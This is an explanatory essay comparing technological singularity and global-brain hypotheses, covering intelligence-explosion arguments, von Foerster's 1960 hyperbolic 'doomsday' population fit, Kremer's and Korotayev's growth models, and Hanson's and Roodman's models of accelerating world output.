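# The Technological Singularity and the Global Brain: Two Accounts of Humanity's Long-Run Future

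## What the singularity and global-brain hypotheses claim

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes so fast or so strange that human life cannot continue as we know it. The global brain is the worldwide network of people, computers, stored knowledge and communication links, regarded as a single system that learns and solves problems. Both ideas rest partly on the observation that change has sped up over history. Most writers on the singularity expect the decisive step to come from a machine that surpasses its makers, while writers on the global brain expect it to come from the connections among billions of people, with computers as part of the network.

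### Early statements of the singularity

The term "singularity" comes from *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary in which Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend, a founder of game theory and modern computing, about the accelerating progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. He was paraphrasing the conversation, and nothing in the passage concerns thinking machines. The passage follows a remark by von Neumann that people might one day lose their curiosity about science. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. The phrase may therefore have meant a loss of all pattern rather than unlimited growth, but Ulam did not explain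 it.

The statistician Irving John Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, such a machine could design better machines, leading to runaway improvement that Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good thought that somebody would probably build one before 2000, which did not happen, and that human survival depended on building it early.

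In *Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) used "singularity" to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or biologists might improve the human brain. People might become so closely coupled to their computers that the pair would count as superhuman. Or a large computer network might "wake up" together with its users, an idea very close to the global brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge thought that without superhuman minds, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

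The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), described the singularity as a future period in which rapid technological change transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil based his case on a trend more than on any one invention. He argued that technology continues biological evolution by other means and that its powers grow exponentially, until people merge with the technology they have made. He printed the words in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann as von Neumann's own and took them to mean that progress is exponential, though Ulam wrote only that it was accelerating.

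### Three meanings that do not imply one another

The word "singularity" had at least two senses by 1993 and a third by 2005. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into schools and gave each a modest core claim and a bolder one.

He called Kurzweil's school "accelerating change." Its core claim is that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive.

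Vinge's school is called the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, from behind which no light returns. Its followers argue that every past advance came from human brains, and that a world with better brains would be different in kind. The strong version of this view is that nobody can predict such a world at all, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires a mind at least as good.

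Good's school predicts an intelligence explosion. If technology can produce minds smarter than the smartest people, those minds can improve the technology, which can then produce still smarter minds. The strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, so that intelligence rises far beyond the human level before reaching any physical limit.

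Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support each other while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will do in 2099. This assumes that the world after that arrival is predictable, which contradicts the strong event horizon claim. It also assumes that the pace of improvement stays the same once much faster minds take over the design work, which contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim.

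Even among the modest versions, one can be true while another is false. Technology could go on accelerating for a long time without producing a mind above the human level, which is the glut that Vinge described. A superhuman machine could appear and invalidate every forecast, yet fail to build a better successor, because the difficulty of the next step might grow more than the machine's intelligence has. An intelligence explosion could also follow decades of slow progress rather than a smooth acceleration. Fast technological change is therefore weak evidence for an intelligence explosion, and the failure of a dated forecast like Kurzweil's does little to weaken Good's argument.

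People disagree about whether the singularity has begun partly because they define it differently. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Axios added that the industry had yet to achieve full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI with little human guidance. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), experts said we are not, because AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. Someone who defines the singularity as accelerating change can agree with Altman and still accept the Sydney experts' point about self-improvement.

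Philosophers have mostly settled on Good's meaning. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) used the word for an intelligence explosion through machines that design better machines. He set aside a loose sense, which covers any rapid change with unpredictable results, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. David Thorstad (2024), a critic of the hypothesis, likewise describes the singularity as the result of an intelligence explosion, a fundamental discontinuity in history after which humanity's fate would depend largely on its dealings with artificial agents.

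### The global brain and its three sources

The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen is both the main historian of the global brain and one of its advocates. (Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in complex systems.) In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen (2011) defined it as the collectively intelligent network that people form with their computers, knowledge bases and communication links. He called the term a metaphor. Nobody controls the network, and its knowledge is spread over all its parts, but like a brain, it can make decisions, solve problems and learn new connections. The physicist Peter Russell coined the expression in 1982, but Heylighen traced the idea to three older lines of thought.

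One line of thought treats society as an organism. In his *Principles of Sociology* (1876–1896), the British philosopher Herbert Spencer pointed out that a society, like an animal, becomes more complex as it grows, has parts that depend more and more on each other, and far outlives its members. But he rejected the part of the comparison that the global brain depends on. In a higher animal, he wrote, consciousness sits in a small part of the body, whereas in a society every member feels and thinks, and no part can become the organ that does so for the rest. Heylighen replies that Spencer had no concept of a worldwide information network. This answers at most half of the objection, since such a network would give society something like nerves but wouldn't show that anything is conscious apart from the people it connects.

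Another line of thought began with the encyclopedia. By the end of the nineteenth century, no single work could hold everything known, and the Belgian Paul Otlet, the founder of documentation science, designed a system of documents joined by links. In 1935 he imagined machinery that would register everything in the universe as it happened, so that anyone could call up a passage on an individual screen from an armchair. In 1938 H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent world encyclopedia that a large staff would keep up to date and everyone could consult. He expected it to bring peace by giving humanity a common understanding. The prediction largely came true in the World Wide Web and Wikipedia, but they did not bring peace. Heylighen judged Wikipedia close to the world memory that Otlet and Wells had in mind but still far from an active, autonomous global brain.

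The third source is religious. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, held that complexity and consciousness increase together as evolution proceeds. He thought that the noosphere, a layer of human thought around the Earth, follows the biosphere, and that humanity would eventually reach a kind of shared super-consciousness within it.

Heylighen criticizes each line of thought. Those who see society as an organism tend to ignore conflict within it, and rulers have long used the comparison to defend the existing order. Otlet and Wells trusted central planning too much and underestimated how hard it is to unify knowledge that changes and depends on context. Teilhard's followers assume that enough communication will produce a higher mind, but do not explain how. Heylighen instead looks for mechanisms in evolutionary theory and cybernetics, especially those that restrain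 free riders, the members of a group who benefit from cooperation without contributing to it. He accepts that humanity is not yet a superorganism.

A world-system is a set of societies so closely connected by trade, war and the exchange of information that they change together. World-systems theory treats this set, rather than the single nation or empire, as the unit of history. The theory offers a third account of the long run, in which history is the growth of one connected society.

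### Three kinds of growth

All these accounts involve things that grow faster as they get bigger, and the arguments over them are often about which curve the growth follows.

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size, so each doubling is shorter than the last. Logistic growth starts out exponential, is fastest at an inflection point, and then levels off at a ceiling. The table starts all three at 1. The exponential quantity doubles every ten years, the hyperbolic one follows 20/(20 − t), where t is the year, and the logistic one has the same initial percentage rate as the exponential but a ceiling of 100.

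| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 4 | no finite value | 3.9 |
| 40 | 16 | – | 13.9 |
| 70 | 128 | – | 56.4 |
| 100 | 1,024 | – | 91.2 |

The general hyperbolic formula is N = C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T is the date at which the formula breaks down. N therefore doubles each time the remaining time, T − t, halves. In the table, T is year 20, so the first doubling takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half, and the infinitely many doublings together take exactly twenty years. The percentage growth rate is 1/(T − t), or N/C, so it rises in proportion to N, from 5% a year at the start to 100% a year in year 19.

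Mathematicians call the date T a finite-time singularity. The formula becomes infinite at T, but no real quantity does. After year 20 its values are negative, so whatever it describes must stop following the formula before then. The next section concerns a population equation of this form.

Chalmers takes an example from an early essay by Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' work. Once machines of human ability do the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and the speed at each one lies on the curve C/(4 − t), where t is the number of years since the machines began designing. This is the singularity in Chalmers's strictest sense. He does not expect it to happen in full, because the laws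 of physics limit speed and energy. He argues only that these limits probably lie far above the capacity of human brains.

Kurzweil's curve has no such date. He says that growth rates at the singularity "will still be finite", but so high that the curve looks vertical. An exponential grows by the same factor in every equal interval, so no point on it is special, and the "knee" where he says it turns explosive moves when the scale of the graph changes. If there is a singularity on an exponential path, it has to be defined by something other than the curve, such as the moment when machines match people.

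Every forecast that starts from a trend faces the problem that early logistic growth looks almost exponential. The percentage growth rate of a logistic quantity N is its initial rate multiplied by (1 − N/K), a factor that is almost exactly 1 while N is far below its ceiling K. In year 20 of the table, the logistic value is only 3% below the exponential one, a gap that ordinary measurement errors would hide. By year 100, the exponential value is eleven times larger. Kurzweil tells a parable about lily pads that cover less than 1% of a lake and, seven doublings later, all of it. He uses it to show, correctly, that people underrate exponential growth, but the pads cannot double an eighth time because the lake is full. Early data cannot show where the ceiling is, so anyone who extends a trend needs a separate reason to think it is far off.

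### Common ground and differences

The accounts share the idea that evolution has a direction. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, from physics and chemistry to a cosmos full of intelligence, and Teilhard argues that complexity and consciousness rise together. World-systems theorists describe networks of societies that grow until one network spans the globe. Heylighen admits that evolutionary theory gives this idea surprisingly little support, because variation is undirected and selection works on selfish competitors. Biologists accept that separate units have sometimes combined into larger wholes, as cells did to form animals, but they regard such steps as rare and difficult.

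Both hypotheses also hold that change speeds up with scale or connection. Better designers build still better ones, and more contributors to a shared store of knowledge leave more for others to improve. Neither kind of feedback determines the shape of growth, which depends on how the percentage growth rate changes as the system grows. A constant rate gives exponential growth, a rate that rises in proportion to size gives hyperbolic growth, and a rate that falls towards zero as resources or easy ideas run out gives an S-curve.

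The two accounts differ over what does the thinking. In Good's account a single machine is enough, and people may drop out of the process once they have built it. Heylighen's network includes people throughout, and he expects it to become more intelligent step by step. The two processes could also fail for different reasons. An intelligence explosion stalls if each improvement makes the next one too hard to find. A global brain can fail to form, even with very clever machines, if its members gain more by exploiting one another than by cooperating.

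## Population growth that speeds up with population

The best-known hyperbolic curve in the study of history describes world population. In *Doomsday* (1960), Heinz von Foerster, a physicist and cyberneticist at the University of Illinois, and his students Mora and Amiot fitted the curve to two thousand years of population estimates. They calculated that if growth continued in the same way, population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The forecast failed, but the actual population was slightly ahead of the curve for more than thirty years after publication. Economists later worked out a mechanism that would produce such a curve.

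### The equation of 1960

The article begins with a population in ideal conditions. If birth and death rates per head are constant, the difference between them, a, is constant too, and the population N grows exponentially: dN/dt = aN. In a real environment, crowded animals compete for food and attract predators, so biologists usually assume that a falls steadily as N rises, which gives a logistic curve. This curve describes populations of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

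Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people might do the opposite, because they can communicate. Creatures that cannot communicate are stuck in a contest in which one animal's gain is roughly another's loss. People can form coalitions, and in the language of game theory a population with strong enough links acts like a single player whose only opponent is nature. A larger coalition may be more versatile and so better at reducing dangers and raising living standards. On this hypothesis, growth per head rises with numbers, and the three wrote it as a = a₀N^(1/k), leaving k for the data to settle. The growth equation becomes dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k), and its solution is

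N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where K is a constant that depends on a₀ and k. If k is exactly 1, this is the simple hyperbola C/(T − t), with t₀ in place of T.

They then took 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to their own day, and left out any that seemed merely to repeat another. A least-squares fit gave t₀ = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990, with a typical error of about 7%. The point 0.87 of the way through 2026 falls in the middle of November, hence the Friday the 13th, though the error range runs from 2021 to 2032. Because k is so close to 1, the fitted equation is nearly dN/dt = N²/K, so each extra billion people adds about 0.56 of a percentage point to the annual growth rate. (The article gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the time remaining before t₀, but its own equation gives 0.50, as on any simple hyperbola.)

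The three also estimated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date with the same formula and the evidence of their day. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The three thought their own 1960 prediction was accurate to within ten years. These margins measure how precisely the data determined t₀ on the assumption that the rule would continue to hold, which the data could not show.

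Von Foerster and his colleagues called t₀ "doomsday" because on that date N becomes infinite and "the clever population annihilates itself". Population had stayed near the curve through several technological revolutions, so they concluded that food supply had always kept up and would do so for a few more generations. Our great-great-grandchildren would therefore not starve but "be squeezed to death". Their article proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate by about half, to an average family of just over two children. The means it mentioned included heavy taxes on larger families. TIME magazine reported at the time that von Foerster did not believe in a literal infinity and was using the equation to draw attention to birth control. The physicist Brandon Carter's "doomsday argument" is unrelated. It estimates how long humanity will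 last from a person's place in the order of all human births.

### The formula against the record

For 1958, the time left is 68.87 years. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 66.0, and dividing 179 billion by 66.0 gives 2.7 billion. The table repeats this calculation for later dates. The recorded figures for 1970 to 1990 come from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the 1958 figure lies between his numbers for 1950 and 1960. The figures after 1990 are United Nations estimates.

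| Year | Years left | Formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 68.87 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 1970 | 56.87 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 46.87 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 36.87 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 0.87 | 205 | 8.3 |

For a generation the formula's figures were too low. Stuart Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the debate that followed in *Science*. Readers sent letters in 1961, and the three replied in 1962 with an article on the difference between projections and forecasts. In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked in a title whether doomsday was on target. About a year later, the demographer Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, put world population at 4 billion, when the formula gave 3.7 billion. Umpleby titled his own 1987 check "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".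 World population reached 5 billion that year, when the formula gave 4.7 billion.

Accounts differ slightly on when population fell behind the formula. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming*, found it still ahead in 1994, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday* (2026) reports that it began falling behind in about 1993. The formula gives 5.6 billion for 1994, almost exactly the recorded population, so the two curves must have crossed in the mid-1990s.

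Population growth had stopped speeding up with population by the 1970s, some twenty years before the total fell below the curve. In Kremer's data, world population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, the fastest rate in the series, when the formula required only 1.6%. In the 1970s both figures were about 1.9%, and in the 1980s the population grew by 1.8% when the formula required 2.4%. The extra growth of the 1950s and 1960s had put the total ahead of the curve, and that lead took some twenty years to disappear, so the total still fit the forecast in 1987.

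The United Nations expects world population to rise from about 8.3 billion now to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*, a news agency report from July 2026. These projections come from *World Population Prospects 2024*, which the UN Population Division still lists as its flagship report. According to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*, the UN puts the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80%, up from 30% a decade earlier. APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* describes a study of 236 countries and territories by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think world fertility is probably already below the level that replaces each generation and that population could peak sooner, near 9 billion around 2056.

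### Why the curve fitted: more people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues offered an equation and a suggestion about coalitions, but they did not explain how a larger population makes itself grow faster. Kremer explained this with two assumptions.

Technology is non-rival, meaning one person's use of an idea leaves it just as available to everyone else. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers use it or a million. If everyone has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, twice as many people will produce twice as many ideas, which everyone can use. Technology, A, therefore grows at the rate gp, where p is population and g is research productivity per person.

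The other assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, who held that population grows until it uses up any surplus from better technology. With technology A and population p, output on a fixed amount of land is Ap^α. Because α is below 1, each extra worker adds less than the one before, and income per head falls as population grows. Population rises when income is above a certain level and falls when it is below, so it settles where income equals that level. There, population is proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)). If α is two-thirds, the exponent is 3, and technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people at the same income.

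Together, the two imply that population grows at the rate gp/(1 − α), which is proportional to population itself. This is the hyperbolic equation again. If technology had improved at a steady rate regardless of population size, population would have grown only exponentially.

Kremer tested this on population estimates that go back a million years. Across 37 periods, annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each extra billion people, close to the 0.56 implied by the 1960 fit. The relation also held when he used only the data after 200 BC. Populous countries need not grow faster than small ones, because ideas spread across borders. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but it can use inventions from at least as many people.

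A rival explanation is that technology feeds on itself and the number of people is irrelevant. To produce the same population curve, the yearly increase in technology would have to rise with about the fourth power of its level. Kremer thought technology had doubled since the Second World War, which under this explanation would have made its growth rate eight times higher. No such increase occurred. This is strong evidence against such steep feedback, but weaker feedback could still operate alongside the effect of population.

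### The test on isolated regions

When two quantities both rise over time, that is weak evidence that one causes the other, so Kremer compared separate populations. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the much smaller Flinders Island nearby. These regions presumably began with similar technology and with populations proportional to their land area. The larger ones should then have produced more ideas and ended up with better technology and more people per square kilometre.

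The table describes the regions around 1500, just after Columbus reached the Americas. The last column gives the densities the model predicts for the other regions when its one free constant is set to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
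| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | – |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and any means of making fire, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if land area made no difference, the four regions that remained inhabited would fall into this order by chance 1 time in 24, and all five 1 time in 120.

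The ranking is impressive, but those odds are only for getting it by pure chance. Larger landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals that people can domesticate, which would produce the same order without any effect of population on ideas. Five cases are too few to separate the two explanations. The model also predicts the densities much less well than their order. It gives the Americas less than a sixth of their recorded density, and Kremer admits that it needs a stronger effect of population than his regressions found; the effect is more than six times stronger. At that strength, the Old World would have been growing by about 1.4% a year in 1500, when recorded world growth was about 0.25%, and its population would have become infinite in the 1570s. The test supports the idea that isolation and small numbers slow invention, but it provides very little evidence about the exact equation.

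### A model in which surplus grows too

In the 2000s the Russian anthropologist Andrey Korotayev and his colleagues reached the same curve by another route. They treat humanity as one World System in which innovations spread, and use two equations. N is world population and S is the surplus per person, meaning what each person produces beyond the minimum needed to keep the population constant:

dN/dt = aSN

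dS/dt = bNS

In the first equation, population grows faster when there is more surplus to feed children. In the second, a version of Kremer's idea, more people produce more inventions, which raise the surplus. Dividing the second equation by the first gives dS/dN = b/a. If both quantities start near zero, surplus per person is proportional to population, with S = (b/a)N. Putting this into the first equation gives dN/dt = bN², which has the solution N = 1/(b(t₀ − t)), the 1960 formula with k = 1. The physicist Fowler (1983), in *Binary Population Growth Processes*, had also reported that world population grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size.

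In the simple version of Kremer's model, income per head never rises because population growth immediately absorbs every gain, while in Korotayev's it rises throughout. Both models produce the same population curve, so choosing between them requires evidence on long-run output. A single World System is also doubtful for most of the period, since the Americas and Australia shared nothing with the Old World before 1492, but this matters less than it seems to because most people lived in the Old World.

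### Why the acceleration stopped

The growth rate began to fall because of the demographic transition, the change from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates fall first, and population grows fast until birth rates follow. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége* (2026) attributes the failed forecast to this transition. Medicine, hygiene and better food let more children survive, and families then chose to have fewer, helped by contraception and the move to cities. Rhein-Zeitung quotes the demographer Frank Swiaczny as saying that women had four children on average in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now. Population is still rising largely because the big generations born earlier are now having children.

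Kremer's fuller model produces this without an outside cause. Population can grow only so fast, because people have a limited number of children even in the best conditions. Technology's growth rate has no such limit in the model and keeps rising with population. Eventually technology improves too fast for population growth to keep up, and income per head starts to rise. Extra income leads to more surviving children when incomes are low, but to fewer once incomes are higher, because parents' time is worth more and they spend longer on education. The acceleration thus raises income to the level at which population growth stops speeding up. Technological growth after that depends on how hard new ideas become to find.

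Others attribute the slowdown in growth to limited resources. The blog post *End of the world in 2026* argues that the 1960 model went wrong by leaving out finite resources. Its sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, multiplies the growth equation by 1 − (N/M)^μ, where M is the largest population the world can support and μ sets how sharply growth slows near it. The corrected model no longer predicts an infinite population, and it fits recent data. But the post also reports that several choices of the constants fit well, so the data do not determine M. The differences among countries are also hard to explain by a shortage of resources, which should slow growth in the poorest countries first. According to Rhein-Zeitung, population is shrinking, or soon will be, in many rich countries of Europe, North America and East Asia, while it is growing fast in sub-Saharan Africa.

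Von Foerster and colleagues asked for a birth rate about half that of 1960 and an average family of a little over two children. The world now has both, with a birth rate that IBTimes UK puts at slightly less than half its 1960 level. A few governments limited family size, but otherwise the world reached these levels without anything like a peoplo-stat.

### How far to trust the ancient figures

Nobody counted the world's population in the year 1 or in 1500, so figures for those years are estimates. If scholars made these estimates with a theory of growth in mind, a good fit to them could simply reflect that theory. The 24 estimates used in 1960 came from works such as the *World Almanac*, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a 1906 book of facts, along with more careful studies by demographers.

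Kremer relied mainly on the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who in 1978 added up population estimates for separate regions. Their estimates draw on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses for the period after 200 BC, and on archaeology for earlier periods. Kremer gave two reasons for thinking that errors had not created his result. First, a figure that is too low in one period makes the growth that follows look too high, so random mistakes link small populations with fast growth, the opposite of what he found. Second, if McEvedy and Jones had a model in mind, it was one in which population jumps after a great invention and then levels off.

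He also ran the regression on three other sets of estimates. Each extra billion people went with 0.50 to 0.82 of a percentage point more growth, compared with 0.52 in the main data. The agreement is weaker support than four independent estimates would give, because scholars of ancient population borrow from each other and the four sets may represent fewer than four independent judgements. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background note for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, points out that the economist Angus Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500.

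The 1960 formula gives 95 million people for the year 1, 187 million for 1000 and 362 million for 1500, while McEvedy and Jones estimate 170, 265 and 425 million. In a set of 24 points, an error as large as the one for the year 1 would by itself push the typical error above the 7% that von Foerster and colleagues reported, so their estimate for that date must have been much lower than 170 million. The famous precision of the fit therefore depends partly on ancient population estimates that later scholars have nearly doubled. The doomsday date is not tightly fixed either, since *End of the world in 2026* gets a reasonable fit to the data now available with a date around 2100 and k at 1.17.

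The acceleration does not depend on such details. In Kremer's data, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, by 0.073% from then to 1600, and by 2% in the 1960s. Even if the figure for the year 1 were wrong by a factor of two, growth in the 1960s would still be more than ten times faster than in any long period before 1600. It is much less certain that the rise followed one smooth hyperbola. When Kremer ended his data in 1960, he found a break at 1800, which would fit a separate acceleration during the Industrial Revolution. He suggested that research productivity may have risen, but the population figures alone are not enough to tell whether he was right.

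## World output: past acceleration and tests for a future explosion

Falling birth rates stopped population growth from speeding up, but income per person has kept rising. Researchers looking for an accelerating trend therefore now tend to study gross world product (GWP), the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), by David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, put GWP at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC and $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas its earliest doublings probably took thousands of years.

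The early output figures depend mostly on population estimates. The figure for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, an estimate of bare subsistence, and most people lived not far above that level until about 1800. Uncertainty about ancient population therefore makes the output figures uncertain too.

World output grows much faster now than it did in ancient times, and there are two accounts of how growth sped up. In one, the economy grew at a steady rate for very long periods, with a few jumps to much higher steady rates between them. In the other, the growth rate rose with the size of the economy all along, with random setbacks and spurts.

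### Growth in separate modes

The economist Robin Hanson made the case for jumps in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He took a series of world output that the economic historian Brad De Long had built from population estimates, and replaced its oldest figures so that it ran back to two million BC. He then looked for a few exponential curves that together fit its 54 data points.

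The simplest way to combine the curves is to add them up. A new economy that starts small and grows fast makes almost no difference to the total for a long time. Once it is larger than the old one, the total grows at roughly its rate. This version needs four curves. One of them, which doubles every 58 years from 1730, has no obvious meaning and seems only to smooth the step from farming to industry.

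Hanson therefore preferred a formula that lets each transition be sudden or gradual. It combines an old economy x and a new one y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, the total is their sum. When a is large, the total is close to the size of the larger economy, so the transition is abrupt, and when a is close to 0 the transition is very slow. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson explains the difference by arguing that farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other.

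| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Doubling time, preferred formula | Became the largest part (preferred formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both versions miss the data by less than 2% on average. The best hyperbola he could fit misses by 10% and becomes infinite in 2004. However, each of his versions has eight adjustable constants, compared with two or three for a hyperbola, which accounts for some of the better fit.

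To estimate the next mode, Hanson assumed that the next jump would be about as large as earlier ones. He measured each jump by how many times the doubling time halved, which was 7.9 times between foraging and farming and 7.2 times between farming and industry. He added a third case, the growth of animal brains before humans. Brain size doubled about every 34 million years, and the doubling time halved 7.3 times between that mode and foraging. Halving the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years between 7.2 and 7.9 times gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The abstract of a December 2000 version "weakly suggests" that a mode with a doubling time of days might appear within a century.

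Three jumps are a very small sample, and one of them is in brain size rather than output. The range is also less precise than it looks, because it depends on the choice of formula. The plain sum fits almost as well and gives a range of about two and a half weeks to four years. In *The Great Cycle Rule*, Hanson later rounded his doubling times to a quarter of a million years, a thousand years and fifteen years. Applying the same method to these figures gives a next doubling time between three weeks and three months.

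The details of the model have held up poorly since 2000. Industry had already gone through 9.2 doublings by then, more than farming (7.6) or foraging (8.9). If it had lasted only as many doublings as farming or foraging, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996 respectively. The preferred formula also had the economy slowly approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years (growth of nearly 12% a year), but the actual doubling after 2000 took nineteen. Part of that gap may come from De Long's estimates, which include an extra quadrupling between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. Spread evenly, that is about 0.7% a year, and adding it to growth since 2000 would shorten the doubling time only to about sixteen years.

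Hanson also had to explain why faster growth didn't start earlier. His simplest answer is that a growth mode is impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. A faster process can also exist inside a slow economy for a long time before it affects total output. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double.

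### Smooth acceleration with random shocks

Roodman tested the other account with an equation that extends the one von Foerster and his colleagues used for population in 1960. The technical version is Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. He put it on a preprint server in May 2026, but the text dates from June 2020 and the data end in 2019, so its results are not an update. The equation is

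dY = (sY^(1 + B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1 + B))dW

where Y is GWP and dY is its change over a very short time dt.

The term sY^(1 + B) represents the output that people put back into the sources of growth, such as tools, skills and research. Here s sets how much they put back, and B is the scale effect. If B is 0, this part of growth is exponential, and if B is above 0, it speeds up towards an infinity, as the 1960 curve does. The term δY is a loss or gain at a constant rate, such as the loss of forgotten knowledge. Without δY and the random term, the model is the 1960 equation with B in place of 1/k, and a B of 1 gives the simple hyperbola.

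The last term adds chance. dW is a random step, as likely to go up as down, and σ sets how large the steps are. Because growth depends on the economy's size, a plague that shrinks the economy also lowers its later growth rate. One early shock can therefore shift later developments by centuries or prevent them altogether.

Roodman chose the square root because it makes the equation solvable. If X is Y^(−B), X shrinks as the economy grows, and Y becomes infinite exactly when X reaches zero. Apart from the δ term, X drifts towards zero at a constant average speed. William Feller solved the equation for X in 1951, and it's now common in finance. Feller's solution lets Roodman calculate the chance of an explosion from any starting point. With this square root, B also controls the size of the shocks, and Roodman accepts that this may misstate how random history has been.

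His preferred fit starts in 10,000 BC and uses one figure per decade after 1950. It gives a B of 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so the growth rate doubles whenever GWP grows about 3.5-fold. The recorded series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories. When the simulations start from 2019, GWP becomes infinite by 2047 (standard error 8 years) in half of them. Without the random term, growth would pass 30% a year, a common threshold for "explosive growth", in about 2040.

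In Roodman's model, a history starting from the 2019 economy has about a 1 in 10^69 chance of never exploding. He had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible rather than certain.

He also fitted the equation to other versions of the data:

| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred: from 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Preferred, with older figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
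| Preferred, with older figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From 1 million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's estimates from 10,000 BC, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

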